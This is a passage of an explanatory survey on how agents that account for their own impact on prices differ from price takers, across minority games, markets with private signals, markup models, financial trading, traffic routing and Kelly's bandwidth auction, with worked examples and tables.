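When traders account for their own impact on prices, prices approach returns smoothly as α falls and match them only in the limit α → 0. At every positive α, equilibrium investments and prices are both unique, and the traders reach them from any starting propensities.

No impact-aware trader stays out of the market completely. In the Nash equilibrium, the average price is about 1/N below the average return, so investing a little on at least one signal is always profitable. All traders who invest on both signals have the same x and differ only in their leans.

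The next table, calculated from De Martino and Galla's equations for s = 1, compares the two kinds of trader. The variation missing from prices is H divided by the total squared variation in returns. The fourth column gives the typical gap between the two prices in a state, relative to the typical deviation of returns from their average.

| α | Variation missing, price takers | Variation missing, impact-aware traders | Gap between the two prices | Typical lean, price takers | Typical lean, impact-aware traders |
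|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 82% | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 42% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 11% | 45% | 34–58% | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.66 | 0 | 30% | 55% | 1.57 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 7% | 26% | depends on the start | 0.41 |

None of these figures depends on N. With 10,000 traders and α = 0.66, returns typically deviate from 1 euro by a cent, and the two prices differ by about half a cent. The difference found without private signals would be a hundredth of a cent.

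For α = 1 the table gives a range because how far each set of prices is from returns does not fully determine how far the two sets are from each other. Berg and colleagues use the lower end of such a range to prove that the gap persists. If one set of prices is 0.67 from returns and the other 0.33, summed over all states, the two sets must be at least 0.34 apart. The upper end follows because competitive prices are the closest to returns that the traders' signals allow.

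The last two columns measure how much traders use their private information (the typical lean is the square root of the quantity the physicists call q). At α = 1, price takers lean more than three times as strongly as impact-aware traders. An impact-aware trader holds back because leaning towards a signal raises the price exactly when the trader invests most. Less of its information then reaches the price, so prices are further from returns.

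The gap also narrows when states far outnumber traders, since private signals become nearly useless and prices hardly vary in either equilibrium. Berg and colleagues write that Nash prices converge to competitive prices in this limit. In any one state, the gap vanishes relative to the variation in returns, but the distance summed over all states approaches s/2, because each impact-aware trader still adjusts its investment to its signal half as strongly as a price taker would.

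Berg and colleagues simulated markets with 200 traders who learned slowly, and averaged the results over 100 random draws of returns and signals. For both kinds of trader, the distance between prices and returns and the use of signals agreed with the calculations. Below α_c, prices were the same whether price takers started with equal propensities for the two signals or with a strong bias, but the extent to which they used their information differed.

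### Learning faster makes prices more volatile

In the minority game, agents who switch between strategies cause waste even when they learn slowly. In this market, by contrast, each trader settles on a fixed amount for each signal, so the price in each state stops fluctuating when learning is very slow.

With faster learning, each round's return shifts the propensities noticeably, so the price in a given state varies from one occurrence to the next. Berg and colleagues measured this at α = s = 1 for learning rates Γ spanning a factor of 100. Price fluctuations grew roughly in proportion to Γ in both the competitive and the Nash case, but the average price in each state stayed equally far from the return. Faster learning therefore makes prices more volatile without changing their accuracy on average, and it does not explain the gap between the two equilibria.

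De Martino and Galla derive an exact expression for these fluctuations, but evaluating it would require the full history of how the traders adjust. They could calculate only the long-run averages, which do not depend on Γ.

### One Nash equilibrium here, very many in the minority game

The impact correction has opposite signs in the two models. In the market, it adds the squares of all investments to H. The first term of H_η is already bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom, and adding these squares makes it curve upwards in every direction. A market of any size therefore has a single minimum, which is its only Nash equilibrium. In the minority game, the correction subtracts the squares of the probabilities with which agents play their strategies. This bends the surface downwards and leaves many separate minima, each a Nash equilibrium. With 100 agents at α = 1, there are about a billion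 of them.

The economic reason is that a trader can reduce its impact, while a player of the minority game cannot. A trader that invests z euros raises the price by z/N on all z euros, which costs it z²/N. Doubling the investment quadruples this cost, so concentrating money on one signal costs more than spreading it across both. Investing 2 euros on a plus and nothing on a minus costs 4/N in half the rounds, or 2/N on average, while investing 1 euro on each signal costs 1/N in every round. A trader that accounts for its impact therefore spreads its money more evenly.

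An agent in the minority game always adds one unit to one side, which lowers its payoff by 1 in every round, whichever strategy it plays. Mixing strategies doesn't reduce this loss. Price takers mix only because they count the loss against the strategy in use and not against the others. An impact-aware agent doesn't make this error, so it can commit to the better strategy.

The learning rules reflect the same difference. In both models, agents react to a total that already includes their own action. In the market, the trader's own investment raises the recorded price by z/N, and the correction subtracts z/N again for the extra amount the trader pays on its other euros. In the minority game, the correction cancels the agent's own contribution to the total instead of doubling it.

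As a result, impact-aware agents are less specialised than price takers in this market and more specialised in the minority game. At α = s = 1, about 98% of impact-aware traders invest on both signals. Among price takers, 81% invest on one signal only and 19% never invest. In the minority game, impact-aware agents always stick to one strategy, while 43% of price takers do so at α = 1.

The single minimum also makes the calculations more reliable. The simplest version of the replica method, which fails for the Nash equilibria of the minority game, works for both equilibria of this market. De Martino and Marsili warn in their review that some of the contrasts between price takers and impact-aware agents in the minority game do not carry over to this market.

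### Partial correction

Traders may know only roughly how much they move the price. De Martino and Galla used generating functionals to solve a batch version of the market for impact weights between 0 and 1. Their representative trader has two propensities, one for each signal, whereas the two-strategy minority game needs only the difference between two scores.

For any η above zero, De Martino and Galla find the same kind of market at every α, with one outcome and no critical ratio. Simulations at η = 0.05, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 agreed almost perfectly with the equations. They saw no sign of the lasting memory of early disturbances that appears in the minority game when agents correct for their impact.

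Prices change gradually with η. The table shows this for s = 1 and two traders per state (α = 0.5), where price takers would make the market efficient. The figures again come from De Martino and Galla's equations.

| Impact weight, η | Variation in returns missing from prices | Traders who invest on both signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | depends on the start |
| 0.1 | 2% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 90% |
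| 1 | 21% | 97% |

In the minority game below its own critical ratio, waste drops by a finite amount as soon as η is positive. The market's prices cannot jump in this way. Below α_c, the competitive investments make the first term of H_η zero, so their H_η is η times a constant. The minimum of H_η can be no larger, so the investments that reach it give a squared distance between prices and returns of at most η times the same constant, which goes to zero with η.

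Even a very small positive η does change where the traders' investments can settle. Price takers can stop at any of a continuous range of investments that produce the right prices, whereas traders with a positive η all end up at one particular set, though slowly if η is small. Only the correction moves traders in directions that leave prices unchanged, and it erases the effect of their starting propensities at a rate of Γη/(2N) per round. With 100 traders and Γ = 1, differences due to starting propensities shrink by a factor of 2.7 every 200 rounds if η = 1, and every 4,000 rounds if η = 0.05.

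## Other large economies in which individual impact does not fade

Physicists designed the minority game and the market with private signals partly to be solvable. Whether one agent's impact also persists in other large economies depends on what else grows with the number of agents, and on how large the impact is compared with what the agent stands to gain.

### A conjecture about economies with many goods

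De Martino and Marsili end their review's list of open problems with a conjecture about firms that account for their own effect on prices, as in Cournot's market. They expect that if the number of goods or markets grows without limit along with the number of firms, the Nash equilibrium may remain "markedly different" from the competitive one. They state this in one sentence, without proof.

The natural place to test the conjecture is a model that De Martino, Marsili and Pérez Castillo had already solved for price takers in *Typical properties of large random economies with linear activities*. The model has one consumer and many firms, each of which turns some goods into others by a randomly chosen recipe. The numbers of firms and goods grow together in a fixed ratio. The economy has two regimes, and when the recipes waste almost nothing, a sharp transition separates them, much as in the minority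 game. All the firms take prices as given, so the model describes the competitive equilibrium but not the Nash equilibrium. The results in the rest of this section come from other models. They suggest when the conjecture should hold but do not settle it.

Individual impact can also persist in a large economy made up of many small markets. Suppose that 1,000 towns each have two bakeries and a bread market like Cournot's, in which the most anyone would pay for a loaf is 12 euros above its cost. In every town, the Nash price is 4 euros above the competitive price. The gap is still 4 euros with a million towns, because each bakery still supplies half the bread in its own town.

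The conjecture is harder to judge when each firm is a tiny part of every market it trades in. Economists have mostly studied the easier case, in which each firm keeps a small market of its own. Instead of the separate towns, they usually model products that consumers do not regard as identical.

### Products that are not quite the same

Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published the best-known model of this kind in 1977. Each firm sells its own variety of a product, and consumers like variety. If a firm raises its price by 1% while the overall price level stays the same, its sales fall by ε%, however many other varieties there are. (Here ε is the elasticity of demand, not the small gain in the definition of an approximate Nash equilibrium.)

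A firm with unit cost c that charges p earns a profit proportional to (p − c)p^(−ε). This is highest when p = ε(p − c), or

p = c × ε/(ε − 1).

With ε = 5, a product that costs 4 euros to make sells for 5 euros, a markup of 25%. A price taker would keep producing until its price fell to 4 euros.

This formula does not depend on the number of firms. It would if firms also accounted for their effect on the overall price level. If consumers spent a fixed total on N varieties, each firm would then face an elasticity of ε − (ε − 1)/N, and the markup would be N/((ε − 1)(N − 1)).

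| Number of firms | Markup if firms ignore their effect on the overall price level | Markup if firms count it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 25% | 27.8% |
| 100 | 25% | 25.3% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 25.0% |

A firm's effect on the price level fades, as in the textbook argument. But its effect on the price of its own variety persists, because the model assumes that a new variety is never a closer substitute for the existing varieties than they are for each other.

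Whether markups disappear as products multiply depends on how substitutable the products become. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, recount two earlier results. Andreu Mas-Colell argued in 1975 that the competitive outcome returns if all possible products lie within a limited range of characteristics and consumers' preferences vary continuously over that range, because each product then gains close neighbours as the number of products grows. Conversely, Oliver Hart argued in 1985 that markups persist if products remain imperfect substitutes no matter how many there are.

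### How the spread of tastes sets the markup

Gabaix and colleagues study what happens between these two cases. They use a model by Jeffrey Perloff and Steven Salop in which n firms sell versions of a product and each consumer buys exactly one unit. A consumer's liking for each version is an independent random number, and the consumer picks the version for which liking minus price is highest. Firms set prices before they learn what anyone likes.

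If F is the distribution of these likings and f its density, the markup in a symmetric equilibrium is

μₙ = 1/(n(n − 1) ∫ f(x)² F(x)^(n−2) dx).

In a large market, a firm's markup is proportional to the average gap between how much a consumer values their favourite version and their second favourite. A firm sells only to people who like its version best, and it can charge them up to about that gap more than its rivals do before they leave. More competitors therefore lower the markup only if the gap shrinks as consumers have more versions to choose from.

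If tastes are spread evenly between two limits, a consumer's two highest valuations among n versions both lie close to the upper limit when n is large, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An exponential distribution has no upper limit, and the share of consumers who value a version at more than x euros falls by the same factor with each additional euro. The average gap is then the same whether there are ten versions or a million. The tail of a normal distribution falls off faster, so the gap shrinks, but only in proportion to 1/√(ln n). With a Pareto distribution, which has many extreme values, the gap grows.

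The next table sets the markup with 10 firms to 1. The Pareto row uses a tail exponent of 2.

| Distribution of tastes | 10 firms | 100 firms | 1,000 firms | 1,000,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Normal | 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto | 1 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 305 |

In the uniform row, the markup falls at the same rate as in Cournot's market. Gabaix and colleagues regard the normal distribution as the natural benchmark, since a consumer's liking for a product often results from many small influences. With a normal distribution, the Nash price converges to the competitive price, but so slowly that the limit is of little use for describing any real market. Increasing the number of firms from 10 to 1,000 only halves the markup.

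In a large market, the tail index of the distribution of tastes is the percentage change in the markup when the number of firms rises by 1%. It is −1 for the uniform distribution, 0 for the normal and the exponential, and ½ for the Pareto distribution in the table. The index can be 0 even when tastes have an upper limit, because the markup can fall as slowly as 1/(ln n)² if very few consumers come close to that limit.

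The result does not depend much on how consumers spend their money. Gabaix and colleagues obtain the same markups, relative to cost, in a model where people spend a fixed sum rather than buy a fixed quantity, and nearly the same in a third model where both spending and quantity can vary. All three models assume that firms differ only in consumers' random tastes for them, so they present their results as only suggestive for real industries. They do point to some industries that fit, such as mutual funds, which charge fees well above cost, often more than 1% of the assets they manage, even where hundreds of funds compete, and credit cards, whose interest rates stayed far above the cost of funds despite hundreds of competing banks.

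If consumers' tastes in such models are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one dollar, a choice among a million brands of toothpaste is worth at most about $5.25 per tube. This answers a common objection, that the models make consumers implausibly well off because the best of a million unbounded draws could be enormous.

### Bargaining when goods multiply along with traders

General equilibrium theorists have also asked whether traders must far outnumber goods for an economy to be competitive. Most of their results concern the **core** rather than Nash equilibrium. An allocation is in the core if no group of traders could all do better by trading only among themselves.

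Suppose two people live on an island, one with 10 loaves of bread and the other with 10 bottles of wine. Both value a basket at the number of loaves times the number of bottles. If one of them ends up with t loaves and t bottles and the other with the rest, no further trade can help one without hurting the other. Every t from 0 to 10 is therefore in the core, while price takers would each end up with 5 loaves and 5 bottles.

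The core shrinks as more people join the same island. Suppose there are two bread owners and two wine owners, and a proposed deal gives each bread owner 2 loaves and 2 bottles, worth 4, and each wine owner 8 of each. The two bread owners could leave with one of the wine owners, taking 20 loaves and 10 bottles. They could give the wine owner the same 8 loaves and 8 bottles and split the remaining 12 loaves and 2 bottles. Each bread owner would have a basket worth 6 instead of 4, so the proposed deal is not in the core. As more pairs of bread and wine owners arrive, only deals that give everyone close to 5 loaves and 5 bottles remain in the core.

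Adding more islands does not shrink the core if each island has its own kinds of bread and wine that nobody elsewhere wants. A million islands hold two million people, but there are also two million goods, and each person's only possible trading partner is the other person on their island. The core on every island is therefore as large as before.

Two papers examine this limit in general. In *Nonatomic Economies and the Boundaries of Perfect Competition*, Joseph Ostroy and William Zame (1994) showed that an economy with infinitely many negligible traders and infinitely many goods may not be perfectly competitive, depending on whether its markets are thick enough. Under a classic theorem, the core of an economy with infinitely many negligible traders contains only competitive allocations. Rabee Tourky and Nicholas Yannelis (2001) argued in *Markets with Many More Agents than Commodities* that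 this theorem relies on an unstated assumption that agents far outnumber goods.

These results lend some support to De Martino and Marsili's conjecture, since the number of goods per trader matters in both. But the core concerns what groups can achieve by bargaining, while the conjecture concerns firms that each act alone, and the outcomes can differ. Koutsougeras notes that when an economy grows by adding copies of the same traders, identical traders always receive the same goods in the core, but not necessarily in a Nash equilibrium. His proof that Nash equilibria approach price taking uses the same assumptions about tastes and endowments as the known results for the core, and keeps the number of goods fixed.

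### Small effects on many prices

The harder version of the conjecture, in which each firm is small in every market, can be explored with a simplified production economy of C goods and N firms. Each firm has a recipe that uses up some goods and makes others, in random amounts whose squares add up to 1, so a typical amount is 1/√C. The total amount used equals the total amount made, so the general level of prices does not matter to a firm. Before any firm produces, prices differ from good to good with a standard deviation of 1 euro. Making a unit of a good lowers its price by 1 euro, and using up a unit raises it by 1 euro.

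With 10,000 goods, a typical entry in a recipe is 0.01. A firm that runs its recipe once changes each price by about 0.01 euros, which is negligible next to price differences of about 1 euro. But all of these changes hurt the firm, because they lower the prices of what it sells and raise the prices of what it buys. The loss is about 0.01 × 0.01 euros per good, or about 1 euro over all 10,000 goods.

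The firm gains or loses about 0.01 × 1 euro on each good, and these amounts mostly cancel, as they do for a strategy in the minority game. The total over 10,000 goods is only about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 euro, so the loss from the firm's own impact is as large as its profit margin. This remains true with a million goods.

As in Cournot's market, price takers expand until the margin is zero, while impact-aware firms stop expanding when the margin equals their own scale. The next table gives the typical difference between a good's Nash price and its competitive price in large random economies where firms can also run their recipes backwards.

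| Goods | Firms | Typical price gap, euros |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.46 |

The gap disappears at the rate Cournot found when only the number of firms grows, but stays the same when the numbers of goods and firms grow together. The calculation is essentially the same as for the market with private signals, with goods in place of states of the world and firms in place of traders.

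This makes the conjecture plausible for recipes that involve a large share of all goods, but does not prove it for the random economy that De Martino and colleagues solved, where firms cannot run backwards and prices follow from a consumer's preferences instead of straight-line demand. It also does not cover recipes with only a few ingredients. A firm that trades in five goods has a large effect on each if few other firms trade in them, as in the example of the two bakeries. If thousands of other firms trade in the same five goods, its impact should fade as usual.

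### Traders who learn from the price

Martin Hellwig attributed "schizophrenia" to traders in the standard competitive models of financial markets, because each takes the price as given although it influences that price, and also studies the price to learn what others know. In *Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition*, Kyle (1989) let each trader account for its effect on the price, and found that prices then reveal less information than in the competitive equilibrium. He also found that as traders become small, the market may approach monopolistic rather than perfect competition, so that each trader keeps some power over price.

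Later work identified conditions under which this happens. *Information and strategic behavior* (Rostek and Weretka, 2015) studies an auction in which *I* traders buy and sell a divisible good. Each trader is uncertain how much it values the good, and its value for an additional unit falls by μ with every unit it acquires. It sees a noisy signal of its own value and submits a schedule of how much it would buy or sell at each price. Traders' values can be correlated.

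A trader's **price impact**, λ, is the amount by which the price rises when the trader buys one more unit. When values are independent, λ = μ/(I − 2), which vanishes as the market grows. When values are positively correlated, other traders also take a higher price as evidence that the good is worth more, so they become less willing to sell, which pushes the price up further. With the same information and at the same price, an impact-aware trader buys or sells only a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of what a price taker would.

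The next table uses Rostek and Weretka's formula with μ = 1 and signal noise with half the variance of the values. The last column is for a market with two equal groups. Members of the same group have identical values, and the two groups' values become more alike as the market grows.

| Traders | Price impact, independent values | Price impact, correlation of 0.5 between all traders | Price impact, two groups that become more alike |
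|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.26 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

In the last column, price impact settles at 1, so even in an arbitrarily large market, traders trade only half as much as price takers would. The market price is still the competitive one, as with the equally risk-averse institutions in Anthropelos's model, because buyers and sellers reduce their trades in the same proportion.

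Individual impact survives in a large market only under demanding conditions. Rostek and Weretka prove that traders become price takers as the market grows if the average correlation between their values stays below some fixed limit less than 1. This holds even when traders form two equal groups with identical values within each group and unrelated values across groups, since the average correlation is then about one half. For impact to survive, the gap between the correlation and 1 has to shrink at least about as fast as 1/I, where I is the number of traders. Almost everyone then values the good alike, and a trader's own signal adds almost nothing to what the price already shows. The amounts traded therefore shrink toward zero, even though each trader still influences the price.

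Before that limit is reached, a larger market can be worse than a smaller one. Rostek and Weretka give examples in which newcomers make everyone's values more alike, so price impact first rises with the number of traders and then falls. In another example, each trader's expected gain falls whenever the market grows. They explain that more similar traders have less to gain from each other, which can outweigh the benefit of having more people to trade with.

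### When risk shrinks as fast as impact

Lee and Kyle (2017), in *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging*, found a different way that individual impact can persist in a large economy. In their model, risk-averse traders have two reasons to trade a risky asset. Each has private information about its value, and each starts with a random holding that they would like to reduce or increase to limit their risk. Traders also use the price to help infer what the others know.

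Lee and Kyle measure competition by the ratio χ of the quantity a trader chooses to the quantity it would choose if it ignored its own price impact. They find that

χ = R/(2λ + R),

where λ is the price impact and R is the cost of bearing risk, equal to the trader's risk aversion times the variance that remains after it has learned from the price. What matters is therefore not whether λ goes to zero, but whether it does so faster than R.

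Suppose that more and more traders arrive, each with the same risk aversion, the same quality of information and the same typical starting holding as those already there. Suppose also that together they know everything there is to know about the asset. As their number grows, the price becomes ever more informative, so the remaining risk shrinks. Price impact and risk both fall in inverse proportion to the number of traders, and χ settles at a value below 1. If M traders share each piece of information, that value is

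χ = (MB − 1)/(MB + 1).

B measures how strongly traders want to hedge relative to how much they know. It is the square of risk aversion times the standard deviations of the asset's value and of the starting holdings, divided by the precision of each trader's information.

With B = 3 and one trader for each piece of information, χ is ½. Each trader trades half as much as it would as a price taker, even when the market has infinitely many other traders and each holds a negligible share of all the information. If 10 traders share each piece of information, χ is 0.94, and it approaches 1 as M grows, because traders who know the same thing compete away each other's advantage.

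The mechanism resembles the one in the market with private signals, where a trader's impact and the value of its signal also shrank at the same rate. Here, though, traders who learn from the price become so sure of the asset's value that even a tiny impact deters them from trading more.

Perfect competition returns if any part of the asset's value depends on something no trader has information about. R then never falls below some positive level, while price impact still goes to zero, so χ goes to 1. The same happens in models that give traders a fixed cost of holding the asset, such as the μ in Rostek and Weretka's auction, which is why price impact persists there only if values become almost identical. Real assets nearly always carry some risk that nobody can foresee, so the result helps explain how price taking can fail but is weaker evidence of how often it fails.

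The outcome also depends on how the market grows. In the case above, each newcomer brings its own information and its own holding to hedge. Lee and Kyle also consider a market in which more and more traders divide a fixed total of information, willingness to bear risk and shocks to holdings. Each trader's motive to hedge then strengthens relative to its motive to speculate, and the market becomes perfectly competitive as long as there is something to hedge.

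If the motive to hedge is too weak (MB below 1 in a large market), no equilibrium with trade exists. To study this case, Lee and Kyle add a few traders who buy and sell at random regardless of cost, then let their number of trades shrink to zero. In the limit, the informed traders do not trade, but each one's bid still moves the price halfway toward that trader's own valuation.

Lee and Kyle use this case to reinterpret a paradox described by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If prices reveal all information, nobody has a reason to pay for it, but then there is no information for prices to reveal. The paradox assumes that traders take prices as given. In Lee and Kyle's model, prices reveal all information only when there is no trade, so traders would not pay for information they could not use. Without private information, they would trade to hedge their risks, and there is no contradiction.

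Whether individual impact fades also depends on who joins the market. Rahi (2021) and a co-author model a market in which some bidders know their own value for an asset and others try to infer theirs from the price. The market becomes perfectly competitive as the number of informed bidders grows. But it remains somewhat illiquid when uninformed bidders can enter freely, because they fear trading against people who know more and hold back more when prices are more informative.

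Rostek and Yoon (2025), in *Imperfect Competition in Financial Markets*, describe a common framework for such markets that now covers trading on one central exchange and trading in separate places, both in a single round and over time. They argue that accounting for traders' impact has changed how economists interpret financial data and design markets.

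## Waste, evenness and fairness under the two kinds of behaviour

Whether a group does better when its members count their own impact depends on the game and on how "better" is measured. In the minority game, price takers make the average use of the two sides as even as possible, while impact-aware agents make waste as small as possible. These goals can conflict. In a Nash equilibrium nobody switches strategies, so the whole imbalance is systematic and unevenness equals waste. With two strategies per agent and as many situations as agents, both are just over 0.19 per agent. Price takers waste more, about 0.35, but their unevenness is only about 0.15.

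Road traffic and auctions of network capacity offer cleaner comparisons, because a single number, total travel time or total benefit, ranks the outcomes.

### A bridge and a bypass

One unit of traffic has to cross a river by a bridge or a bypass. The bypass always takes an hour. The bridge takes as many hours as its share of the traffic, so it takes half an hour if half the traffic uses it and an hour if all of it does. Price takers choose the bridge as long as it is faster, so they all end up on it and travel for an hour, as if there were no bridge. Total travel time is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when half the traffic takes each route.

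Now suppose that k equal companies control the traffic. A company that has x units on the bridge, out of a total of X, considers sending slightly more. Each extra unit takes X hours to cross and also slows the company's own traffic by x hours in total, while it saves an hour on the bypass. The company therefore stops where X + x = 1. Adding this up over the k companies gives kX + X = k, so

X = k/(k + 1),

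and total travel time is X² + (1 − X) = 1 − k/(k + 1)².

| Who controls the traffic | Share on the bridge | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 company | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 companies | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| 10 companies | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| 100 companies | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Price takers | 1 | 1 |

A single company reaches the optimum because all the traffic it slows is its own. As the number of companies, k, grows, each ignores a larger share of the delay it causes, and their advantage over price takers shrinks roughly as 1/k, as in Cournot's market.

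Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, show that this pattern holds on any road network if the companies are equal and all send their traffic between the same two places. Price takers minimise the sum, over all roads, of the travel times added up as each road fills from empty to its actual load. The k companies minimise a weighted average of that sum and total travel time, with weight 1/k on total travel time. Total travel time therefore never rises when equal companies merge into fewer equal ones, and it is never higher than with price takers.

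### Networks where counting one's impact backfires

Companies of unequal size can also route traffic without raising total delay above what independent drivers would cause. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler proved in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (2012) that coalitions of drivers reduce total delay when all the routes run side by side between two places. In *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* (2010), Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang extended the guarantee to any network that can be built by joining roads end to end or side by side. They start with companies of equal size, a case Cominetti and colleagues had already settled, and gradually move traffic from smaller companies to larger ones. If the delay on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic, total delay never rises during this process. They then show that the comparison with independent drivers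 is no worse for other convex delay functions.

The guarantee fails when companies travel between different places. In an example from Cominetti and colleagues, company A ships 2 units and can use a north road or a middle road. Company B ships 3 units and can use the middle road or a south road. Travel time on each road equals its load, except on the south road, where it is twice the load.

| | Load: north | Load: middle | Load: south | A's travel time | B's travel time | Total |
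|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price takers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Impact-aware companies | 1.48 | 2.43 | 1.09 | 3.46 | 7.02 | 10.48 |

The price takers' outcome minimises total travel time. When travel time is proportional to load, an extra unit of traffic adds twice the road's travel time to the total, so agents who equalise travel times across roads also equalise the time that extra traffic would add on each road. Moving traffic from one road to another therefore cannot reduce the total.

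Impact-aware companies depart from it because each counts only the delay it causes to its own traffic. A bears all the delay it causes on the north road, but most of the delay it causes on the middle road falls on B. A therefore moves about half a unit from north to middle, which speeds up its own traffic and slows B's. This leaves A better off by 0.54 and B worse off by 1.02.

A company can even hurt itself. In another of their examples, the travel time on a shared road equals the total traffic on it. Independent drivers, who make up one unit of traffic, choose between this road and a private one that takes 1.9. A company with one unit of freight chooses between the shared road and a detour that takes 2.8.

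If the company takes travel times as given, it sends all its freight along the shared road. Drivers join until the load reaches 1.9, and total travel time is 3.8. If the company accounts for its own effect on travel times, it diverts a tenth of its freight to the detour so that the rest moves faster. But independent drivers fill the freed space, so the shared road still takes 1.9. The company's travel time rises from 1.9 to 1.99, and the drivers gain nothing. The company cannot reverse this increase alone, because every driver is now on the shared road and bringing the diverted freight back would raise its travel time to 2.

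Keeping all the drivers off the shared road would cut the total to 2.9, and the impact-aware outcome is 34% above that. When delays are straight lines, price takers' total is never more than a third above the optimum, so counting one's impact can lead to a worse outcome, relative to the optimum, than price takers reach on any such network. Cominetti and colleagues prove that the excess is at most 50% for impact-aware companies. The example does not need infinitely many drivers, because in a slightly adjusted version, replacing them with 94 small companies is enough to push the excess above a third.

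### Kelly's auction

In Kelly's scheme for sharing a communication link, each user bids a sum of money. The price per unit of capacity is the total of the bids divided by the link's capacity, and each user receives an amount of capacity equal to its bid divided by the price. The auction always allocates the whole link, so allocations differ only in how much each user gets.

A price taker raises its bid until another unit of capacity is worth the price. Every user's last unit is then worth the same, so moving capacity from one user to another cannot increase the total benefit. Kelly proved that price takers maximise the total benefit, provided that each extra unit is worth no more to a user than the one before.

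An impact-aware user knows that a higher bid also raises the price. If it holds a share s of the link, it stops bidding when

(1 − s) × (value of another unit) = price.

A user with 1% of the link hardly holds back, but one with half the link stops buying when another unit is still worth twice the price to it.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, calculated how much of the total benefit this can waste. In their worst case, one user values a link of capacity 1 at 1 per unit, and many small users value it at ½ per unit. If all users were price takers, the user who values the link most would get all of it, for a total benefit of 1. The next table gives the Nash equilibrium.

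| Number of small users | Large user's share | Price | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.48 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 50.2% | 0.498 | 0.751 |
| No limit | 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The outcome gets worse as more small users join, with the loss approaching a quarter of the possible benefit. Competition among the small users leaves each with little influence on the price, so each bids almost its full value, while the large user keeps half the link and continues to hold back its bid.

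If a second user also valued capacity at 1 per unit, the loss would disappear. The two would each take half the link at a price of ½, the small users would have no reason to bid, and the total benefit would be 1. The loss therefore arises because only one user has the highest valuation, and the number of users is a poor guide to it.

Payments cancel out in the total because the link's operator receives what the users pay. As a group, though, the users do better in the Nash equilibrium. As a price taker, the large user pays 1 for capacity worth 1 and gains nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, it holds back and pays 0.25 for capacity worth 0.5. The small users break even in both cases, and the operator's revenue falls from 1 to 0.5.

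Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the loss never exceeds 25%. They first replace each user's benefit curve with a straight line that has the same slope at the equilibrium. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged and can only worsen the comparison with the optimum. Suppose the user with the highest value, 1 per unit, holds a share d. By the condition above, the price is 1 − d. Everyone else who buys capacity values it at no less than the price, so the total benefit is at least

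d + (1 − d)².

This is lowest at d = ½, where it equals ¾.

The same guarantee holds for networks in which users bid on each link separately and can split their traffic among several routes, but only after a change to the rules. Suppose every user needs two links in a row and one is wider. Some user always has more of the wide link than it can use and gains by cutting its bid there, so no Nash equilibrium exists. Johari and Tsitsiklis therefore let users request capacity for free on links where nobody else pays.

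The efficiency loss differs in other auctions. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, study an auction modelled on Cournot competition. It is also fully efficient with price takers, and with impact-aware users the loss is at most a third if each link's marginal cost rises linearly. Kelly's auction remains a standard test of strategic behaviour, and Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, use it with language models as the bidders.

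### Even use is not equal treatment

Unevenness, H, compares resources with one another and does not measure how the agents fare. In the two-option minority game with 101 agents, outcomes with the same waste, and even the same unevenness, can have very different distributions of payoffs among the agents.

| Outcome | Waste, σ² | Unevenness, H | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 101 | 0 | −1 for everyone |
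| 51 always choose one side, 50 the other | 1 | 1 | −1 for 51 agents, +1 for 50 |
| 50 always choose each side, one agent tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | 0 for 100 agents, −1 for one |
| Agents take turns at being the odd one out | 1 | 0 | −0.01 for everyone |

Slow price takers who start alike produce the first outcome. They take turns by chance, so their average payoffs even out slowly. A coin-tosser's payoff typically varies by about 10 from round to round, so the agents' averages still differ by about 1 after 100 rounds and by about 0.1 after 10,000.

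Impact-aware agents can settle into the second outcome, in which 50 agents always win and 51 always lose. It is the least equal of the four outcomes, yet no agent does worse than a coin-tosser does on average. Someone who cares only about the worst-off agent would therefore be indifferent between this outcome and coin-tossing, while someone who cares about the gap between agents would prefer coin-tossing.

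In the third outcome, which learners with an impact weight between 0 and 1 reach, only the leftover coin-tosser loses on average.

The last row combines low waste with equal treatment, but agents need some way to arrange it. Marsili and colleagues describe a pact in which two players toss one coin and use the result to decide which side each takes. They always take opposite sides, so one gains what the other loses, and each breaks even in the long run. If 50 pairs did this and everyone took turns being the agent without a partner, the average loss would be 1/101 per round. The pact would hold without enforcement, since both players benefit, but the minority game does not let players communicate.

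A company that controls many trips can have its drivers take turns on the slow route. With two companies at the river, a third of the traffic spends an hour on the bypass while the rest crosses the bridge in 40 minutes. Cominetti and colleagues make a similar point about route-guidance services that minimise their customers' total travel time. Some customers get slow routes, but if the service assigns routes at random, each can expect a shorter trip on average.

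### Proportional fairness

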